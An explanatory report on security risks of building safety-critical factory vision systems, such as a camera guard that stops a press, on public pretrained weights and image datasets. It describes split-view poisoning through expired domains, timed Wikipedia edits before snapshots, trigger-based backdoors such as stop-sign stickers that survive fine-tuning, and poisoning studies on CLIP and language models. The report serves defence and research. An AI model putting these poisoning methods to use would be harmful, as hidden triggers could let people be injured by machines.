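# Security risks of building safety-critical systems on public pretrained vision models and image datasets

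## What an industrial vision system takes from the public

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Factories use it to read labels, find cracks in welds and detect people near dangerous machines. Most of it now uses neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights using example images.

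Few industrial builders train a vision model from scratch. Most download a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general collection of images and published for reuse, and then train it further on a smaller set of their own images. This further training, called fine-tuning, is cheap and works. But a safety-critical system, one whose failure can injure or kill, may then contain photographs, model parameters and code from people the builder has never heard of. An outsider might cause such a failure through one of these public parts.

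### A camera that stops a machine

In a hypothetical metalworks, a camera guard protects the people near a press. The camera looks down on a marked area of floor around the press, and a small computer beside the press stops the motor whenever a person steps in. Although the guard is invented, every part of its software has a real counterpart that anyone can download.

Several times a second, the computer takes a picture and rescales it. The network's first part, the backbone, turns the pixels into features, which are numbers that represent edges, textures and shapes. The rest of the detector uses those features to find regions that may hold an object, and gives each region a box, a label and a score between 0 and 1. Finally, a short rule that the builder wrote opens a relay and stops the press if a box labeled "person" has a high enough score and overlaps the marked area.

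The weights reach the metalworks in three stages. Researchers first trained the backbone, ResNet-50, to sort photographs from a collection called ImageNet. ImageNet has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, all labelled by hand, according to *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Builders usually train on a subset with 1,000 categories. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used open-source neural network toolkit, then joined the backbone to a detector named Faster R-CNN and trained the combination on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators marked and named the objects. PyTorch's reference page for the detector, *fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn*, lists both datasets. A copy of the developers' training notes on the code-sharing site DagsHub records 26 passes through COCO on eight data-centre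 graphics processors.

The builder's own training stage is far shorter. PyTorch's *TorchVision Object Detection Finetuning Tutorial* (2023) finetunes a COCO-trained detector, similar to the guard, to find pedestrians. The script passes twice through 120 of the dataset's 170 images, tests on the other 50, and finishes in under 47 seconds. On the test images the detector reaches an average precision of 0.991, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed people and false reports. This score counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. When the scoring also requires tighter boxes, the figure drops to 0.763. Fifty pictures of pedestrians would be weak evidence of how a detector performs in a metalworks, but the tutorial shows how little a builder has to add to a pretrained model.

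PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* lists 41,755,286 weights for the published detector. The builder replaces its final layer, which sorts objects into COCO's categories, with one for two classes, person and background. The new layer has 10,250 of the resulting model's roughly 41.3 million weights. Fine-tuning adjusts most of the others, but by default it freezes the two earliest of the backbone's five layers. If the COCO run kept the same default, as its published command suggests, those two layers still hold exactly the values from ImageNet training when the guard goes into use.

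Before installation the builder converts the network for the small computer. PyTorch supports export to ONNX, a file format that lets one program run a network built in another, and the builder may also round each weight from 32 bits to 8 so that the network runs faster. By then the following has come from outside:

| Part | What the builder took |
|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet photographs for the backbone, COCO photographs for the detector |
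| Labels | ImageNet's categories, COCO's boxes and object names |
| Architecture | Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone |
| Weights | One file of about 160 MB |
| Training code | Scripts for training and evaluation, from the code site GitHub |
| Libraries | PyTorch, its vision package torchvision, and the packages on which they depend |
| File format | PyTorch's own weights format, then ONNX |
| Hub | PyTorch's download server; for many other models, a model hub such as Hugging Face |

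The builder supplied photographs of the press, the stopping rule and the wiring.

### Why builders reuse public parts

Cost explains much of this. Building a dataset like ImageNet from scratch is slow and expensive, so developers start from it and add only what the new task needs, as Lohn describes. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations find it too hard and too costly to collect enough labelled data, and rely on public or commercial sets. Developers also use public data to improve accuracy. A metalworks could photograph its own floor for a year and still have fewer kinds of clothing, posture and light than COCO offers.

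The saving in code is just as large. According to Lohn, Google's engineers found in 2016 that neural networks could cut the company's translation software from 500,000 lines to 500. Those 500 lines relied on libraries that other people maintain, including TensorFlow, which had 2.5 million lines.

Public parts also have a security benefit. Thousands of people run the same detector, so anyone who finds a flaw can warn the rest, and a researcher with no connection to the metalworks can test the weights the guard started from. A secret model from a single supplier gets no such scrutiny. Secrecy does not keep attackers out either. Lohn describes how intruders altered the code in Juniper Networks' closed network equipment, and how the changes went unnoticed for years.

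Openness makes inspection possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. The encryption software OpenSSL was open source, and a handful of volunteers maintained it. When its Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. Model weights are harder to inspect than code. A programmer can read a line of code and see roughly what it does, but reading 41 million decimal numbers doesn't reveal what a network does, so people have to run it and observe its behavior.

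### What a builder can know about a download

Provenance is the record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it. The camera guard's record has gaps that are easy to overlook. When the builder loads the COCO detector, PyTorch's code skips the separate download of ImageNet weights because the COCO file already contains a backbone. The builder therefore sees only one file listed, with no reference to ImageNet. The tutorial's helper scripts come from the current version of a GitHub repository rather than a fixed one, so two builders who follow the same instructions a month apart may run different code. Lohn judged it "virtually impossible" for anyone building a machine learning system to find out who had shaped all of its components.

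The basic way to check a download is to compare its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. PyTorch puts the first eight or more digits of a file's hash in the file's name, so that a program can compute the hash again and compare. The guard's weights file has the digits 258fb6c6 in its name, and current PyTorch code makes the comparison. This is an improvement on 2021, when Lohn complained that machine learning libraries generally did without hashes or relied on MD5, for which attackers had long known how to make a good file and a bad file with the same hash. Checking is still inconsistent. In MMEngine, another toolkit for training networks, the download function checks the hash only if the user turns the check on.

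Checking only eight digits also does little to stop an attacker. Each digit has 16 possible values, which makes about 4.3 billion combinations. That is enough to catch a damaged download, but an attacker needs only about 4.3 billion attempts on average to produce a malicious file with the same eight digits, and a single modern computer can manage that. The full hash has 64 digits, too many for any such search. Even a full match proves only that the builder has the file the publisher meant to distribute, not that the publisher's training data were sound.

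A failed hash check can also be hard to interpret. In *Hash key error while downloading pretrain model called efficientnet*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, the official weights of an image classifier failed the check because the software expected a hash beginning 3dd342df but computed one beginning 7f5810bc. A later release fetches the weights under a name that contains 7f5810bc, and users in the thread got past the error by upgrading. The mismatch looks like a clerical error, but a user who saw it had no independent record to rule out tampering, and the corrected hash came from the same publisher as the file.

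### The protected site

The builder trained the guard on an office computer, but the guard works in a different setting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term operational technology (OT) for programmable systems and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, from industrial control systems to door access systems. Office computing is information technology (IT). According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), IT managers worry most about the confidentiality and integrity of data, whereas in OT human safety comes first and protection of the industrial process comes next.

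Availability, meaning that equipment runs when the plant needs it, shapes nearly everything else. Operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the user both need to test a software update thoroughly before installation, and the system may need to be validated again afterwards. Some operational technology (OT) machines lack the memory or computing power for security software, and some vendors withdraw support if the customer installs any. IT equipment typically lasts three to five years and OT equipment 10 to 15, so a vision-based guard installed in 2026 could still be running the same model weights in 2041. Public software changes much faster. By Lohn's count, TensorFlow's developers listed 34 vulnerabilities for 2020 alone.

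Plants have traditionally kept such equipment off the internet, in some cases behind an air gap, which means it has no outside network connection. NIST now warns that air gaps are not enough, because operators keep connecting OT to office networks. Even perfect isolation would not stop an attacker who has planted a hidden behaviour in the weights of a system like the guard. An authorised engineer brings the weights across the gap at installation, and the attacker can then trigger the behaviour by showing the camera an object.

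If the guard misses a person, the press may crush someone. False detections don't hurt anybody, but they keep stopping the press, production suffers, and a shift supervisor may eventually switch the guard off. Smith and Ingram list a flood of false positives among the things attackers may now want from an AI system, along with slowing it down. A person who walks at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 centimetres in half a second, so a guard that has become half a second slower can be as bad as one that misses people. NIST states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable", which excludes some obvious remedies, such as a scanner that holds back each picture until it has finished checking it.

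### Four ways in

**Altered data.** Anyone who can change a network's training images or labels can change what it learns, and altering a small share of the images may be enough. The builder of the guard never handles ImageNet or COCO, so the change would reach them only as a slight difference in the weights. A crude attacker swaps labels, while a subtler one adds a trigger, a pattern or object that activates a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, when it appears in a picture. Lohn describes researchers who used a particular pair of eyeglasses to fool a face recognition system. For the guard, the trigger might be a sticker on a hard hat that makes the detector miss the wearer.

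**Altered weights.** An attacker can also tamper with the model itself, either by publishing an altered one or by replacing a good file with a bad one on its way to the builder. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Smith and Ingram cite studies of object detectors in which rounding the weights, a step in converting the model for installation, itself brought out the malicious behaviour. Tests of the full-size network can therefore miss malicious behaviour in the rounded one that the builder installs.

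Some common file formats for model weights can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. The harm need not involve vision, because an attacker can use this code to gain access to the machine that loads the model, which may be the builder's workstation or a computer inside the plant. Smith and Ingram advise builders to check signatures or hashes, use the safe loading options that many libraries offer, and test new models on an isolated machine first.

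**Knowledge of the model.** The weights from which the guard started are public, so anyone can study them to look for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make an untampered network go wrong. Smith and Ingram are sceptical about some of this research because attacks that succeed in academic papers may fail in real conditions, and an intruder who already has access to the computers often has easier options. Putting the guard on an isolated network blocks that access, however, so the camera may be the best route left.

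### Accident, fault and attack

Most public resources are trustworthy, as Lohn grants, and many of their faults are ordinary errors, such as a mislabelled photograph, a bug or an outdated file name. But attackers can exploit accidental flaws. In 2019 researchers found a vulnerability in NumPy, a library on which most machine learning software depends, that let an attacker run arbitrary code; its severity score was 9.8 out of 10. Lohn also describes flawed image-resizing code in major libraries. An attacker could arrange pixels so that a person saw a university campus, but the network classified the shrunken image as a triceratops. A person in front of a camera cannot control individual pixels, so this trick threatens stored image files, such as training sets, more than the guard's live view.

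The difference between accident and attack matters most when engineers calculate how safe a system is. Suppose they test the guard with 3,000 people who enter the marked area, and it misses none. A standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) then gives 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below one in a thousand, assuming that future entries resemble the tested ones. That assumption holds for dim light or a worn lens if the test included them in realistic proportion. The result does not cover the sticker on the hard hat, which was in none of the trials because only the attacker knows about it, and which will appear when the attacker chooses.

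Sharing a public model also weakens redundancy. NIST notes that some OT systems run duplicate components in parallel so that one can carry on when the other fails. If two cameras each miss one in a thousand people entering, for unrelated reasons, both miss the same person about once in a million entries. But if both cameras rely on the same downloaded weights, a person with a sticker that fools the model gets past both at once.

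## Tampering with large public image datasets

A sticker can fool two cameras at once only if someone has trained their shared model to respond to it. One way to do that is to alter the training photographs, long before the builder downloads the model. The metalworks guard was trained on ImageNet and COCO, which people assembled and labelled by hand. Many newer backbones are trained on much larger collections that nobody has looked through. The best known come from LAION, a non-profit that a German high school teacher founded in 2021, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). If the metalworks replaced its ResNet-50 with an open model trained on LAION's collections, the guard would inherit any flaws in that data.

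### Lists of links

LAION-5B has more than 5.85 billion entries but contains no images (LAION, 2023). Each entry gives the web address of an image and the text that described it on its page. LAION took both from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copying them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B therefore runs a program that visits billions of addresses and saves whatever each server sends.

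An image link can return different content over time because the owner may delete the photograph, replace it, or block automated downloads. Some servers return an error page under the name of an image file. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, another image dataset distributed as links, that includes a safeguard against such files.

*Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) found that 1.12 billion of the roughly 1.4 billion links in the DataComp dataset, or 81 per cent, were valid. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* that 76.1 per cent of the 371.8 million DataComp links they had tried by early April 2026 still produced a file. The two teams tried different selections of links, so the difference between their figures does not reliably show how fast links are failing. Of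 the later requests, about 24 million were refused, 23.6 million led to a missing page, and 10.9 million failed because the site's domain name did not resolve.

An image address in a public dataset may still work but return a different file from the one originally collected. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had kept the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned web images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million returned the same file. Most such changes are not malicious, since websites routinely resize and recompress images. They also happen quickly. About five months after the release of LAION-400M, 175 million of its 408 million images already differed from the originals by a strict measure of similarity.

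Two teams that download the same list a year apart train on different images, and neither can tell from the list. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) describes a team that retrieved under 90 per cent of its DataComp images and fell slightly short of the published reference performance.

### Who controls an old address

The holder of a domain name must pay a regular fee to keep it. If they stop paying, anyone can register the name and choose what every old address under it returns. The caption stays in the published list, but the new owner can replace the picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who use it later see different content at the same address.

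To measure the exposure, researchers looked up every domain name in ten image collections in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a name as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then calculated the share of each collection that an outsider could control for $1,000. The last column below gives that share as a number of images.

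| Collection | Links | Share controllable for $1,000 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2,323 million | at least 0.01% | 232,300 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | at least 0.12% | 14,400 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | at least 0.08% | 2,640 |
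| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | at least 0.61% | 610 |

The conversion is simple. A share of 0.05 per cent is 5 in every 10,000. LAION-400M contains 40,800 groups of 10,000 links, and 5 times 40,800 is 204,000. For 0.01 per cent of the same collection, or 40,800 images, the cost was under $60 a year. (The paper's running text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent for the ten collections, which does not agree with its table. The figures here follow the table.)

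Older datasets have a larger share of images on expired domains. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, the share was 6.5 per cent, against 0.7 per cent in LAION-400M. New datasets are also exposed. On the day COYO-700M was released, an outsider could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for less than $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting links.

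This attack affects only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. To find out whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each collection, answered every request with "not found" and logged the visitors. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have altered.

The researchers also looked for earlier attacks by searching for domains that had both changed owner and changed their images. In Conceptual Captions, where they had the original files, they found one such domain, and its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 4 million domains hosted at least one altered image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence that Conceptual Captions had not been attacked this way, but weak evidence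 for LAION-400M, where most of the domains with altered images went unchecked.

### Snapshots on a timetable

Some publishers, including Wikipedia, avoid dead links by periodically distributing a finished copy of their content. Carlini and colleagues found a different weakness in Wikipedia's copies. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but the copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. Someone who knows this schedule can make a malicious edit shortly before an article is copied, and the edit stays in that copy permanently even after editors remove it from the live page.

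The researchers estimated from 18 months of edit records that an outsider could have placed edits in 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that Wikipedia's blocks and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below that figure. They propose copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that copying in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5 per cent of articles from a randomly timed bad edit.

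Developers mainly use snapshots of this sort to train language models, but a factory would have the same weakness if many employees could add to a shared store of inspection photographs and a script copied the store into the training set every Sunday night.

### How few images are enough

Controlling 204,000 images matters only if they can affect a model trained on 408 million. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions. It converts each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the weights until a picture and its own caption get similar numbers. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. Developers also use the image half on its own as a backbone.

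*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tests two kinds of data poisoning, in which an attacker changes training data so that the model misbehaves. Carlini and Terzis trained models to match images with captions on the 3 million images of Conceptual Captions, using a ResNet-50 to process the images. Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misread one particular picture, and adding three images with false captions achieved this in 40 per cent of trials. A backdoor attack aims to make the model misread any picture that contains a trigger, in this case a small checkerboard patch covering less than 1 per cent of the image. With 300 poisoned images, one in 10,000, the patch produced the attacker's label about half the time. The poisoned models did not score significantly worse on ordinary pictures, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed either attack.

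In those experiments the attacker wrote the captions, which the buyer of an expired domain cannot do. Carlini and colleagues therefore simulated the weaker attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten unrelated pictures and gave each a false label that already appeared in the captions of many images on buyable domains. They then replaced 1,000 of those images, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, with each picture. After training, the model gave six of the ten pictures the false label. In a similar test, nine of ten harmless pictures were classified as unsafe for work. The domains for each test would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

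These results do not transfer directly to the press guard. The LAION-400M test targeted specific pictures, and a camera over a factory floor practically never records the same picture twice. An attacker would need a trigger, which Carlini and colleagues did not test at that scale, so planting one in LAION through expired domains alone is plausible but unproven. Carlini and Terzis also noticed that a backdoor that works in CLIP's own classification can fail once someone trains a new classifier on top of the image encoder. The next case, which concerns the weights themselves, covers how backdoors fare under full fine-tuning.

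Looking through the data by hand would not help much. If 1,000 of 408 million images are bad and an inspector checks 10,000 at random, the chance of seeing even one bad image is about 2.4 per cent.

### Count or share

Enlarging a training set does not reliably dilute poisoned images. Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned images and varied the rest of the training set from 50,000 to 3 million, and the backdoor was equally strong throughout. With only 75 poisoned images, it held in training sets of up to 1 million images and weakened at 2 and 3 million. A network with 1 million weights never acquired the backdoor and one with 30 million always did, so the size of a detector with 41 million weights gives no reason to expect protection.

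Later measurements on CLIP are consistent with this. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), where the attacker tampers with captions, success levelled off at 35 poisoned samples for each target image, and 75 to 250 samples were enough for backdoors triggered by words or sentences. A noisier dataset required more samples. According to the paper, these results support the view that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples.

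The clearest tests of how dataset size affects the number of poisoned examples needed come from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80 per cent in fine-tuning runs on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Training settings affected the number needed more than the amount of clean data did, since a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) raised it from 20 to 90. A review, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), cites a result in which 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

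Two tests on models that answer questions about images seem to suggest that an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, rather than the number of poisoned images. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers that worked poorly with 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data poisoned all worked reliably at about 5 per cent. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks that succeeded almost every time with half the data poisoned failed completely at 0.1 per cent. But when the training set stays the same size, a smaller share also means fewer poisoned images. Only experiments that vary the amount of clean data can separate the two effects, and those favour the count, above some minimum that depends on the model and the training settings. None of them used a detector like the guard's, so a builder should not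 yet assume that such a detector is safe because only a tiny percentage of its training data is poisoned.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Thiel compared the dataset with fingerprints of known abuse images and used classifiers and similarity searches to find more, which outside organisations then verified. He identified 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse material among 5.8 billion, or 0.000017 per cent.

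LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press a day before publication, though Stanford had known for weeks or longer. On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known material, and Stanford had supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images, so nobody there had to open a suspect picture, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. LAION had computed its own hashes in early 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning, to stop outsiders from swapping images.

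LAION also removed far more entries than it had matched. One edition omits a further 65 million entries that its filters flagged as risky, and a stricter edition omits 176 million. A laboratory with an old copy can therefore compare its list with the new one and delete everything missing, without learning which few links were illegal. LAION lists the new collection at 5.53 billion pairs, but taking 176 million from 5.8 billion leaves about 5.62 billion, and the announcement does not explain the difference of about 90 million.

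If a model's publisher identifies its training data only as "LAION-5B", a plant using the model cannot show an inspector from that name alone which images the model learned from. LAION-5B is a list of image addresses that LAION has withdrawn and asked holders to delete. The replacement list is smaller, and many of its addresses now return something else or nothing. Even in 2022, the name would not have identified which images a particular download retrieved. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that the original source of many LAION images is unknown.

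A publisher could still document what a model was trained on by keeping the hash of every training image. The hashes contain no pictures, so the publisher can keep them after deleting the images, and an inspector could use them to check whether a given file was in the set. It also matters which edition of the dataset's image list the publisher used, when it downloaded the images, and which downloads failed. A bill of materials for an AI system can include these facts only if the publisher has kept them.

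Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models", and in August 2024 Runway ML removed an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. This is a practical risk for a plant with long-lived equipment, because the publisher of a backbone may withdraw it during the equipment's life over a fault in data the plant never saw.

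Since then some developers have disclosed less about their training data. Stability AI named LAION as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but for a 2024 model it mentioned only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* suggests that public scrutiny may be the cause. LAION strongly advises against using its collections in industrial settings.

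### Hand-labelled collections

ImageNet and COCO avoid most of these problems. Their publishers distribute the images themselves in archive files, so a download in 2026 can match one from 2016, and a single hash can cover a whole archive. An outsider who buys an old domain gains nothing. To alter the pictures, an attacker would have had to influence the original collection, or would have to break into a download server or offer a false copy elsewhere. (Some datasets on public hubs also come with code that runs on the user's computer, which is a separate danger.)

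Human labelling makes tampering even harder. According to Carlini and Terzis, attackers in earlier research who had to leave the labels looking correct usually needed to poison about 1 per cent of the training data. For the 1.28 million training images of the standard ImageNet subset, that is nearly 13,000 pictures, compared with 300 for their own attack on CLIP. The two figures come from different methods, so the comparison is only rough.

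Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6 per cent, or about 3,000, of the labels in ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set are wrong. COCO also has errors, such as people the annotators missed. Scattered mistakes like these do limited harm in training because they do not push the network in a consistent direction, whereas an attacker's changes do. But they make tampering harder to find, since anyone searching for a few hundred malicious labels will also turn up thousands of honest mistakes. They also make test scores less precise, because a one-point difference between two models means little if 6 per cent of the answers are wrong.

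ImageNet, a curated dataset, cost an estimated several million dollars to label and excludes pictures outside its fixed categories. Carlini and Terzis note that models trained on uncurated web data perform better on pictures unlike those in their training set, which would help a safety system in a dusty hall with changing light. A builder may therefore have to choose between a backbone that handles unusual conditions well and one whose training images can still be obtained.

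### What the defences cost

A hash for each picture stops split-view poisoning. The publisher lists it beside the picture's address and caption, and the download program discards any file whose hash does not match. A new owner of the domain can then remove a picture but cannot replace it. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

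Users still have to turn on hash checks. PubFig and FaceScrub have long offered hashes, but nearly all of their download scripts didn't check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all. Peer reviewers objected that the attack succeeds only where ordinary integrity checks are missing. The authors replied that this was true of every large dataset of the past decade.

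Hash checks are neglected mainly because they discard usable data. A strict check on Conceptual Captions in 2023 would have kept 1.1 million of 3.3 million images and thrown out 1.8 million that were still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made its hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, would save most of this data. But attackers can craft a different image with a matching perceptual hash, so it offers little protection.

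A hash can show only that an image has not changed since the hash was computed. LAION compiled LAION-5B from web data up to September 2022 and computed its hashes in early 2023. If a domain changed hands in between and the new owner replaced an image, the hash matches the replacement.

A dataset that stores its own images does not depend on other people's servers. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes one such collection, which gives every user the same files. It can store the images because they are free of copyright, but this requirement limits it to about 12 million images, while LAION has billions. An image poisoned before it was archived would still reach every user, though an investigator could find it later.

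Filtering means looking for the bad images themselves. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that detectors from ordinary supervised learning can fail on CLIP data, but that others can clean a set the size of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four data-centre processors. If the time grew in proportion, LAION's 5.5 billion pairs would take the same processors about 19 days, which is little computing compared with training. No filter catches everything, though. LAION concluded from its own experience that filters alone are not reliable enough to keep illegal images out.

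The builder of the press guard can't apply any of this to ImageNet or COCO, because the pretrained weights are already trained when the builder gets them. The builder can, however, detect later changes to their own photographs by storing the files, recording a SHA-256 hash of each picture and its labels before the first training run, and checking the hashes before every later run. This takes a few minutes for a set of 120 images.

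## Backdoors carried by pretrained weights

Hashes protect the builder's 120 photographs, but the guard's 41 million weights arrive already trained, and whoever trained or hosted them could have altered them. A builder may hope that fine-tuning removes any tampering, because it changes most of the weights, uses only the builder's own images, and doesn't involve the attacker. Since 2017, several research groups have tested this by planting a backdoor in a vision network, adapting the network to a new task on clean images as a user would, and checking whether the trigger still works.

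### Stickers on stop signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, acted as a dishonest firm that trains networks for its customers. They trained Faster R-CNN, the detector design in the press guard, with a smaller backbone on 8,612 photographs of US road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. For the tampered versions, they pasted a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the lower part of some stop signs and changed those signs' labels to "speed limit".

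| Network | Ordinary signs classified correctly | Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the bomb network's accuracy on ordinary signs comparable to the honest network's, which is true on average. But the bomb network recognised only 76.3 per cent of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3 per cent for the honest one. A tester who checked each class and knew the honest figures would have questioned the drop, but a customer who received only the average probably would not have.

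The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it does.

The researchers tested retraining on a US network in which the sticker only had to cause errors, whatever the wrong label. With the sticker, that network classified 1.3 per cent of US signs correctly. They then adapted it to five categories of Swedish signs, as a user would, by discarding what its last three layers had learned and retraining those layers on clean Swedish photographs. They left the backbone as the attacker had trained it.

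On ordinary Swedish signs, the network built from the backdoored weights scored 74.9 per cent, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent of a network built the same way from clean weights. On signs with the sticker, it scored 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the clean network. The backdoor therefore survived, but it lowered accuracy by only about 13 points, whereas it had caused almost total failure in the original network.

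The backdoor survived in the Swedish network because three groups of neurons (the units whose outputs make up the features) in the last layer of the backbone still responded only when the sticker was in the picture. When the researchers amplified these neurons before releasing the US network, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on stickered Swedish signs and 68.3 per cent on ordinary ones. More amplification lowered these figures to 30.8 and 59.4 per cent. An attacker using this method would have to balance the strength of the backdoor against the risk that users would find the model disappointing and choose another.

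### What an accuracy test misses

In these experiments, the attacker controls the weights before publication and chooses the trigger. The attacker may also write the instructions for using the model, including the advice on which layers to freeze, but does not control how the user trains it. The user sees the weights file, a published accuracy figure and the results of their own tests.

Gu and colleagues assume that a user accepts a network if it reaches a set accuracy on photographs the attacker has never seen. A tampered network can pass this test because its maker trained it on correctly labelled ordinary images as well as mislabelled images containing a trigger, so it still classifies ordinary images accurately. The user's test images do not contain the trigger, so they will not reveal the backdoor, however many the user tests.

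Researchers therefore report two figures:

Clean accuracy = ordinary test images that the model labels correctly ÷ all ordinary test images

Attack success rate = triggered test images to which the model gives the attacker's label ÷ all triggered test images

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the attacker's chosen label is "forklift". Without the trigger, the model labels 900 images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90 per cent. It labels 110 images "forklift", 15 of them wrongly. With the trigger on every image, it labels 400 "forklift", so the attack success rate is 40 per cent. But those 400 include the 110 it already labelled "forklift" without the trigger, so a model with the same clean predictions and no backdoor would score 11 per cent on this measure.

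Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, correct for this with a stricter measure:

Flip rate = images from other classes that get the attacker's label only when the trigger is present ÷ all images from other classes

In the example, if the 110 keep their label, the flip rate is 290 out of 900, or 32.2 per cent. The difference between the two measures matters most when there are few classes. On tissue images with two possible labels, Jin and colleagues measured one older attack at 57.0 per cent by the usual measure and 1.9 per cent by the flip rate. The attack had almost no effect, and the model was giving the attacker's label to images that belonged to that class. A detector that looks for people against a background also has very few classes, so a supplier's "attack success rate" for such a model would be hard to interpret on its own.

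### Aiming at features instead of labels

A backdoor that ties a sticker to the label "speed limit" has a weakness, because a user who adapts the network replaces the layer that holds the labels. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that avoids this weakness by tying the trigger to features. The attacker alters a network so that any image with the trigger produces, at a chosen inner layer, nearly the same features as images of a chosen target, such as a particular person's face.

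The published network has no label for the person the attacker is targeting, so no test of its labels can reveal the backdoor. If a user later builds a face recogniser from the network and includes that person, the user's own training connects the features the attacker planted to the person's name, which completes the backdoor. The attacker could plant it months or years earlier, in case someone later wants to recognise that face.

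Yao and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, road signs, faces and irises, with a square trigger that covered 4 per cent of the image. The attack success rate was 96.6 per cent for digits and 100 per cent for the other three. The attacker needed at most 50 images of the target. With a single image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6 per cent for digits to 92.4 per cent for faces. Accuracy on clean images was about the same as for networks without a backdoor in three tasks, but in face recognition it dropped from 97.4 to 91.8 per cent, which a careful user might notice.

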